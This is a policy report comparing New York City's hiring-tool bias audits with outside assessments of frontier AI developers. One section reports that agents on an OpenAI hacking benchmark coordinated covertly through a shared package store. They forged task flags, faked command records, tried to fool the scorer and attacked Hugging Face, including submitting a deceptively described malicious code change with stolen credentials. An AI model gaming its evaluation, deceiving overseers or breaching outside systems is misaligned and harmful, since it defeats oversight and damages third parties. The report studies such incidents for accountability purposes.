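Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women, so the reported impact ratio for women is 0.90. Another 20 applicants did not give their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 27/120, or 0.225, and the ratio would be 0.75. If the tool had instead selected all 20 women, the ratio would be 1.31. The tool could therefore fail the four-fifths rule even though the audit shows it passing.

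Where the audits disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. This assumption is more plausible, but it still leaves substantial uncertainty for an audit whose main output is a ratio.

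The law allows audits to use "test data" instead of data from real applicants when there are too few past decisions to analyze, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to give every group a similar result, regardless of how the tool scores people. Employers can also pool their data with that of other companies using the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

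Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Illinois improves on this by giving auditors of frontier developers a right to the materials they reasonably need. It also places the duty on the developer, which has the model and the test results. California's new laws leave access up to the client, as New York does, but registered auditors must report important gaps. Even a strong access right can't produce data that nobody collected. A developer that never tested its model without safeguards would have no results from such tests to hand over, just as some employers had no records of applicants' race.

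### The law names a metric but no consequence

The law's supporters hoped that publishing impact ratios would help applicants choose where to apply and pressure employers to use fairer tools. But an employer that publishes a low ratio also gives potential plaintiffs evidence. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a policy report based on the same interviews, quotes a person with experience at a vendor: "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight." Several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then decided not to post it. An employer could reasonably judge that a city fine was a smaller risk than a federal discrimination suit.

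The early audits look much as we would expect if employers were withholding bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, although auditors said many, possibly most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Faulty measurement could also explain the difference. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but the researchers couldn't establish why.

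The results look less favorable in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, where 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because the 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report, so even a small share of low ratios can leave many audits with at least one. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

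The metric for scoring tools can also miss a large gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 0.15 for men and 0.05 for women, and the ratio is 0.33. The bias that Karvonen and Marks found in commercial language models also reappeared under a strict cutoff. An audit should use the employer's cutoff or report the gap at several cutoffs.

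Auditors didn't calculate the required metric consistently. An impact ratio should, by definition, never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Frontier audit laws have nearly the opposite weakness. Illinois requires a judgment on compliance, and state officials can read it in full even if it is embarrassing, but the law doesn't prescribe a number that outsiders could use to compare developers. The lack of such a number is probably unavoidable for now. In California, a company can apparently keep a bad voluntary audit private, while a good audit may help the company in court. If companies respond as New York employers seem to have done, the audits the public sees will be unusually favorable.

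### Enforcement waits for complaints

The city has relied mainly on applicants to report violations. But an applicant who finds no audit usually can't tell whether the law required one. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information and complaints line, and 75% of them never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

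City officials examined 32 companies with published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how the companies had posted the results. These violations were not confirmed, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The city had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted its technology office on these cases. Because all 32 companies had published something, neither review could have caught an employer that ignored the law and published nothing.

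Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult technical experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

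Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the city rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city chose to wait for complaints, and officials could change that without a new law.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since become more proactive in general, with more money and staff, under Sam Levine, who became commissioner this year after working at the Federal Trade Commission. It is unclear how much this has affected its oversight of hiring tools. The City Council also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees but doesn't strengthen the audit requirement.

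Relying on complaints would work even worse for catastrophic risk, because a weak safeguard may not harm anyone until an attacker exploits it. Illinois avoids this by requiring an audit every year, and the EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers without waiting for a complaint. But officials still need the expertise to judge what they receive. New York's officials reviewed 32 companies' audits and missed most of the potential problems.

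### What a thin mandate still built

One person who helps companies prepare for audits told Groves and colleagues that the law was a "first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better. Some evidence supports this. By November 2024, at least 11 organizations had conducted published audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that one audit firm, Eticas, built to automate compliance. Some vendors bought audits that the law didn't require.

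Auditors also said the process gave clients a shared language for discussing AI and made staff feel entitled to a say in how their company used it. But some interviewees earned more from advising companies on responsible AI than from audits. Such advice may help clients improve their tools, but the income from it gives an auditor a reason to keep the client happy. California's AB 1405 addresses part of this conflict by barring auditors from evaluating their own work.

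Some employers stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That reduces bias from algorithms, but it may not reduce discrimination, because human recruiters can be biased too and the law doesn't require audits of their decisions.

The law's most useful product is the public record. Because auditors had to report roughly the same ratios, researchers could compare tools and find the missing data and impossible numbers. The city took its own list of 32 companies from work by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. But there is no official archive. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding audits, and employers or auditors later overwrote some of them with new versions. The researchers recommend that companies file each audit with the regulator, which would publish it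 and keep the old ones. The 2026 state laws don't go that far. Illinois will give the public only a high-level summary of each frontier audit, and California's registry will list auditors but not their reports.

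## Case reports: outside assessments of frontier developers

Outside assessors have mostly worked at the invitation of frontier developers, so what they learn depends on what each company agrees to show them. The most detailed public account comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI let three researchers investigate how its agents had hacked another company.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

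In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent (a model that uses software to work through many steps) gets a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to break in through that particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't let anyone in.

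METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next:

1. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be isolated from the others. They could all install software from a shared store called Artifactory.
2. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in the store. On July 8 one of them began leaving messages there by creating folders with long names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.
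3. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built such a check.
4. Hundreds of agents divided up the work of fooling the scorer. On July 11 about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

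About 95% of the agents ran on what OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls an internal research prototype, which the company did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cybersecurity filters OpenAI had turned off for the test. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

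A dangerous-capability evaluation therefore caused the kind of harm it was meant to measure. Fairness audits have risks too, such as leaking applicants' personal data, but testing a résumé screener doesn't usually require giving a model hacking tools. As a result, much of the spending on secure test environments will benefit only capability evaluations.

### Three researchers, six days and seven questions

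The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and planned to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which made six days in total. They agreed to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
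- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the benchmark contribute to the behavior?

The first six closely follow a list METR had already published for incidents of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded several questions that a regulator would probably want answered, including how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

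The investigators had outside-the-box access. They read the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the prototype, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, although they could ask for more data. OpenAI had the right to redact anything non-public from their report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. METR could disclose these terms, and it wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

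The return visits much improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit OpenAI added a set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check the records' completeness, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A fairness auditor could check an employer's records the same way, by randomly sampling applicants from another source, such as confirmation emails, and looking for each one in the records. In both cases the method misses anyone who doesn't appear in the source being sampled. Here, it would not have revealed agents that communicated only outside the board, although METR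 thought little of the communication happened elsewhere.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free, and the investigators accepted no other payment. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the model came from the same family as those under investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent description, its analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol also made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

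The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because more than 7% contained faked records of commands. Agents had inserted these while testing ways to fool the scorer. All the fakes that METR found were small and obvious.

Few outside groups could pay for an inquiry like this on their own. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators use up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, the hypothetical bias audit with 2,000 test applications would use its four million tokens in less than a second.

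METR also acknowledged that it needs good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It said this pressure had affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. New York's bias auditors face a similar pressure when they depend on clients for repeat business.

### What a single case can establish

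The well-documented Hugging Face attack proves that agents can organize in the hundreds against an outside company. We can't infer from this one case how often to expect such attacks, because it involved one prototype, one shared software store and a benchmark full of impossible tasks. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board (58%) joined the attack, but OpenAI had chosen most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used the board, so the percentage doesn't apply to agents in general. Similarly, a fairness auditor who received only the files of rejected women could learn how the tool had rejected them, but not whether it rejected men less often.

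The inquiry also can't show how other companies would behave, since OpenAI volunteered for it. Participation was voluntary too in METR's pilot earlier in the year, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents used inside their own operations, and gave it access to their best internal models and those models' raw reasoning. But a company could leave the pilot without METR announcing it, so readers of the report can't tell whether any others dropped out.

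Even so, agreeing to an outside review can lead a company to find problems itself as it prepares. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts to share with METR in August noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

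### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic regularly publishes reports arguing that the catastrophic risk from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, answered questions in writing and made staff available for interviews. METR (2026) was more critical of the next report it examined, from February 2026. In its original review, METR found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

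The October 2026 review covered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of a catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company.

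METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

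METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement, because if a model is safe mostly for lack of the capability to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion may not hold for the next model. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 before the review came out. New York's hiring law addresses a similar problem by requiring a new bias audit every year, but a year is a long gap between reviews for a frontier developer.

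In November METR published two more assessments, based on much better access. Anthropic had given it a private version of the risk report and extensive other data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning. METR could publish its main conclusions freely in the companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to describe the redactions and listed which important evidence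 it could and couldn't discuss.

METR's October review appeared without redactions, but METR had seen relatively little. In November it saw far more, and readers had to take most of the key evidence on trust. Fairness auditors can usually avoid this trade-off because an employer can publish an impact ratio without revealing how the tool works or who applied. No equally simple number measures how much AI is accelerating a company's research, and the evidence for any estimate is commercially valuable.

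### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to the idea whether or not other companies followed.

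Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

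SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself.

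The point about authority seems the hardest to answer. A bank supervisor's access comes from the law, and the bank can't end it after an unfavorable report. METR's criticism of the February and August reports suggests it is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, but it doesn't show what would happen if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity rule is easy to check, but operational independence is harder when an inquiry can use $400,000 worth of a company's computing in six days. A public fund that bought computing for auditors would help, and fairness auditors who test language models could use it too.

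Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and the use of repeatable tests matter in addition to access. Outsiders could compare New York's impact ratios, but they would struggle to compare the judgments of six people inside one company with those of a team elsewhere.

Embedded evaluators could be just as useful at a company that makes hiring software. They could see the selection data that vendors were reluctant to give New York's auditors, and could test a new version before employers used it. The evaluators at Anthropic are not well placed to do this for hiring tools built on Claude, because the records of who applied and who was selected belong to employers and vendors.

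### AI Assurance Levels

METR's agreement with Anthropic should count for less if METR has read one document than if it has spent weeks with the company's data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences clear. The levels depend on how much the auditor examines and how much it has to rely on the company's claims.

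| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the whole company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
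| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a fuller review of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The Hugging Face inquiry fell well short of AAL-4 because the investigators had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that its own researchers couldn't use the prototype either. No one yet knows how to run an audit that could rule out this kind of deception, so no one could comply with a law that required AAL-4 today.

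The scale could apply to bias audits as well as to assessments of catastrophic risk. A bias audit would rank low if the auditor used only the figures a vendor chose to supply, and higher if the auditor extracted the records and checked them against another source. New York could require employers to state the audit's level next to the impact ratio. Readers would then have had a warning about the audit that used random numbers in place of the applicants' scores.

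The risks that Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to cover are less neutral. They list four categories:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behavior, such as errors that harm a user or someone else
- information security, such as the theft of a model or of user data
- emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

The examples in the executive summary don't include discrimination. It could fit under unintended behavior, since a model that rates equally good résumés differently by sex has what the summary calls "an unreliable performance profile". But an auditor could cover all four categories without comparing any groups. The EU's Code of Practice leaves a similar gap, so policymakers who want frontier audits to cover bias will have to specify that.

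### Who the auditors are

The people who do this work have different clients and different sources of money, as well as different skills.

| | Bias-audit firms | Evaluation nonprofits | State institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Eticas | METR | UK AISI |
| Main skills | Statistics, social science, employment law | Machine learning, security, sometimes biology | Machine learning, security, biology, with links to national security agencies |
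| Usual client | An employer or software vendor | None in the commercial sense, but they work by agreement with developers | The government |
| Main funding | Fees from the client | Donations, plus free access and computing from developers | Taxes |
| What they could lose by being critical | The client | Access to models and staff | Developers' voluntary cooperation, or political support |

METR refuses payment, which removes one conflict of interest but means the money has to come from somewhere else. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was looking for funding while planning regular assessments of whole companies, which it would combine into a public judgment on the industry. Donors can't easily support such work at every developer, let alone at the thousands of employers that use hiring tools. Fees are probably unavoidable for most bias audits, so rules about fees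 matter more for them than for assessments of frontier developers.

Outside assessment of frontier developers also relies on very few organizations. On its website, METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessments. It also works with UK AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Sharing an evaluator spreads scarce expertise, but several companies and governments could then miss the same risks.

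Fairness-audit researchers raised most of these concerns years ago. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) drew on a catalogue of 438 people and 189 organizations involved in algorithmic auditing or closely related work, a survey of 152 people, and interviews with ten industry leaders. It recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and some way to evaluate and perhaps accredit auditors. It also recommended that audits involve the people a system was most likely to harm.

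Brundage and colleagues recommend much the same measures for frontier developers, including accreditation. They add disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Some of them work at METR and other organizations that assess AI. These organizations could gain from more demand for audits, but the rules would also constrain them. The 2022 recommendation to involve affected people applies least well here. Job applicants can tell an auditor how a hiring tool treated them, but nearly everyone is a potential victim of an engineered pandemic, and very few people know anything useful about how to test an AI for that risk.

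Accreditation requires someone to decide what a competent audit looks like. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) argues that just writing standards could do harm, because inconsistent standards would multiply and advances in AI would soon make them outdated. It proposes a permanent board that would keep revising methods and standards. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit US public companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

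A single board could enforce conflict-of-interest rules for both kinds of auditor, as California's registry is meant to do. It would need separate panels for technical standards. A panel of statisticians and employment lawyers could settle which groups an impact ratio should compare, which confused many of New York's auditors. Biologists and security specialists would find it harder to agree on when elicitation is good enough. The same division would apply to professional training, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, discussed in a 2025 study on professionalizing AI assurance. Auditors of both kinds could take a course in evidence and independence together and then specialize.

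### Organizations and tools that have worked on both sides

Accenture is one of the few organizations with experience of both fields. In 2018 it launched a tool for finding bias in clients' algorithms, and eight years later Anthropic named it as an evaluator. A large consulting firm can hire statisticians for fairness audits and security specialists for dangerous-capability evaluations, which a nonprofit with a small staff can't easily do. But Accenture also sells many other services to the companies it might assess, so it needs limits like those the Digital Services Act places on auditors of large platforms.

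The clearest example of a shared tool is the software that OpenMined, a nonprofit, builds for studying data without handing it over. In one common arrangement, a researcher writes an analysis, the company that holds the data approves it and runs it on its own servers, and the researcher receives only the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two projects that used OpenMined's infrastructure. In one, outside researchers studied social media recommendation algorithms for the Christchurch Call, an initiative against terrorist and violent extremist content online. The other, with UK AISI, dealt with evaluating frontier models, where a tester may want to hide its questions from the developer while the developer hides its model from the tester.

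The first project studied what platforms recommend rather than discrimination, so it was not strictly a fairness audit. But an auditor could use the same arrangement to calculate selection rates from an employer's records without taking a copy. This might reassure vendors that are reluctant to release data, although the auditor would still need a way to check that the records were complete. In a capability evaluation, the software can protect a set of biology questions and a model's weights, but an evaluator who wants to try new prompts, tools and fine-tuning needs much more freedom than a fixed analysis allows.

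## Document studies: what developers publish about each kind of risk

Most people outside a frontier developer learn about a model's risks largely from documents the company publishes. These documents grew out of a form that fairness researchers designed to show how well a model works for different groups of people. Developers have since expanded the form to cover weapons, hacking and much else, and results by group now take up a small part of it.

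### From the model card to the system card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model come with a one- or two-page "model card". They were responding to cases in which people discovered bias only after a product was in use. Joy Buolamwini, for example, found as a graduate student at MIT that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. With a model card, buyers could see in advance how a model's performance differed by race, sex, age or skin type.

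The card would also report results for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a failed 1976 discrimination lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, so it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for factory jobs were men. Separate comparisons by sex and by race could have missed discrimination against Black women.

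The two example cards described a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Each model performed one task, so a researcher could calculate its error rate for each group. A general-purpose language model performs thousands of tasks and has no single error rate to break down by group. People can also misuse it deliberately, and the original form had no section for that. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. By March 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 discussed stereotypes and unequal quality of service alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

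The table compares the 2018 form with the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Field in the 2018 model card | What the 2026 system card has |
|---|---|
| Developer, version and date | The same, plus which of the two configurations each test used |
| Intended and out-of-scope uses | A usage policy, and safeguards that block some requests |
| Training data | A short general description |
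| Results by group and combination of groups | A stereotype benchmark and some multilingual tests |
| No equivalent | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misaligned behavior and the model's own welfare |

The 2026 card runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic gives 31 pages to catastrophic-risk evaluations, 14 to cybersecurity, 27 to the model's own welfare, and seven to political bias, stereotypes and elections combined. The stereotype benchmark gets about three pages, which is still more than Mitchell and colleagues proposed for an entire card. The document is now much longer, and fairness has a much smaller share of it. The contents page also lists outside testing of the model's ability to do AI research and of its cyber safeguards, but lists none under bias.

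### The Transparency Index merges the two kinds of risk

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

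The drop overstates how much companies' behavior changed, partly because Wan and colleagues also rewrote many of the indicators. Several companies, including Anthropic, also did not submit a report, so the researchers gathered the information themselves, without the unpublished facts a company can include in its own report. But some of the decline is real, since some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. The scores are also about a year old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 among the models assessed.

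The index can't show whether companies disclose more about bias or about catastrophic risk. Earlier editions had separate indicators for unintentional harms, such as bias, and malicious ones, such as disinformation. The 2025 edition combines them. A developer earns the point for one indicator if it evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results. The indicator's short definition doesn't name any particular risk, so readers can't tell from the point whether a company tested for stereotypes, help with weapons, or both.

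No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model that has already seen the questions may look fairer than it is on a bias benchmark, or more dangerous than it is on a virology test. Auditors can't correct either score without knowing the overlap.

### Bias reporting since 2022

A second study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), looks at bias directly. The researchers collected the reports that developers published with 186 models, along with 248 later sources, most by outsiders. They scored each report on seven subjects, including bias, energy use and privacy. A 0 meant the subject was not mentioned, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to interpret the results.

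Reuel and colleagues give average scores by quarter. Weighting each quarter by its number of models produces these yearly averages:

| Year | Models | Bias and stereotypes | Unequal performance between groups | Sensitive content, such as hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

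Reporting on bias and stereotypes fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024 and then leveled off. Part of the fall could come from new developers that publish little, but the researchers also found declines within companies. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models, including Llama 1 and 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

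The decline is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. In the last quarter, the bias score rose to 1.09, the highest since early 2023, although that figure covers only 11 models. Reporting on unequal performance, which is closer to what a hiring audit measures, has not fallen steadily since 2023.

The researchers also interviewed ten people at organizations that develop models. One, at a for-profit developer, said bias was not a priority: "Given the current political climate [...] it's something we downplay." The same person said evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required. Another interviewee said companies worry more about toxic output because it can embarrass them. Ten interviews can't establish how common these motives are, but the interviewees' accounts fit the scores, since sensitive content got more detailed reporting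 than bias in every year from 2022 to 2025.

Outsiders' reports averaged 2.64, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. The gap partly reflects how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies on each subject, so an outside study that ignored bias would not have counted as a zero for bias, whereas a developer's report that ignored it did. Even so, outsiders have published a lot of detailed work on bias. They can do this with black-box access to a released model, but that access is often not enough to fill in missing information about dangerous capabilities.

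The study left out joint reports with evaluators such as METR and UK AISI because they covered subjects like biosecurity. It therefore can't show whether developers cut back on bias reporting to make room for reporting on dangerous capabilities. It also measures only what companies disclosed, not the quality of their tests. A developer that described a flawed stereotype benchmark in full could score 3, while one that ran an excellent test and summarized it in a sentence would score 1 or 2. The Transparency Index has the same limitation. Better data may not exist yet. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), nobody has the standardized data needed to track progress on fairness over time.

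### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind report the two kinds of risk

All three companies publish results on severe risks, but in different places. Anthropic and OpenAI put them in the system card. Google DeepMind publishes a shorter model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. The bias scores in the table come from Reuel and colleagues and cover models released up to September 2025.

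| Developer | Where severe-risk results appear | Measures reported with them | Detail on bias, out of 3 | Detail on unequal performance, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card | Biology and cyber safeguards on the public version | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI | System card | Release of GPT-6 Astra to selected customers first | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| Google DeepMind | Separate report, with a summary in the model card | Mitigation plans | 2.00 | 1.33 |

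Anthropic's documents show the clearest difference in how a company uses fairness and dangerous-capability results. In its September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help someone make a known biological or chemical weapon, and therefore deploys it with expanded biological safeguards. The card's summary also reports that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor, and that its results on election-related tests were slightly lower but within the margin of error. The summary doesn't connect either result to the release. In November Anthropic wrote that it can offer Fable 5.2 to everyone because of the model's cyber and biology safeguards.

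The capability results also come with more detail about what people did with the model. Passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the card for Mythos 5.2 describe an exercise with two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria. In that scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A comparable fairness exercise would have recruiters use the model to fill real vacancies and would then compare whom they chose, which a stereotype benchmark can't measure.

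OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on September 3. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as the company's first with "critical" cybersecurity capability. That probably explains why OpenAI first offered it only to customers in a program called Daybreak. Among other safety findings, OpenAI reported that the model handles dangerous requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

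Six days after releasing the system card, OpenAI revised the card's section on alignment. The new text explains how one of the tests relates to the model's training and to the Hugging Face attack, and warns that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable. The change log lists these edits. Auditors of either kind who rely on a system card should record which version they read.

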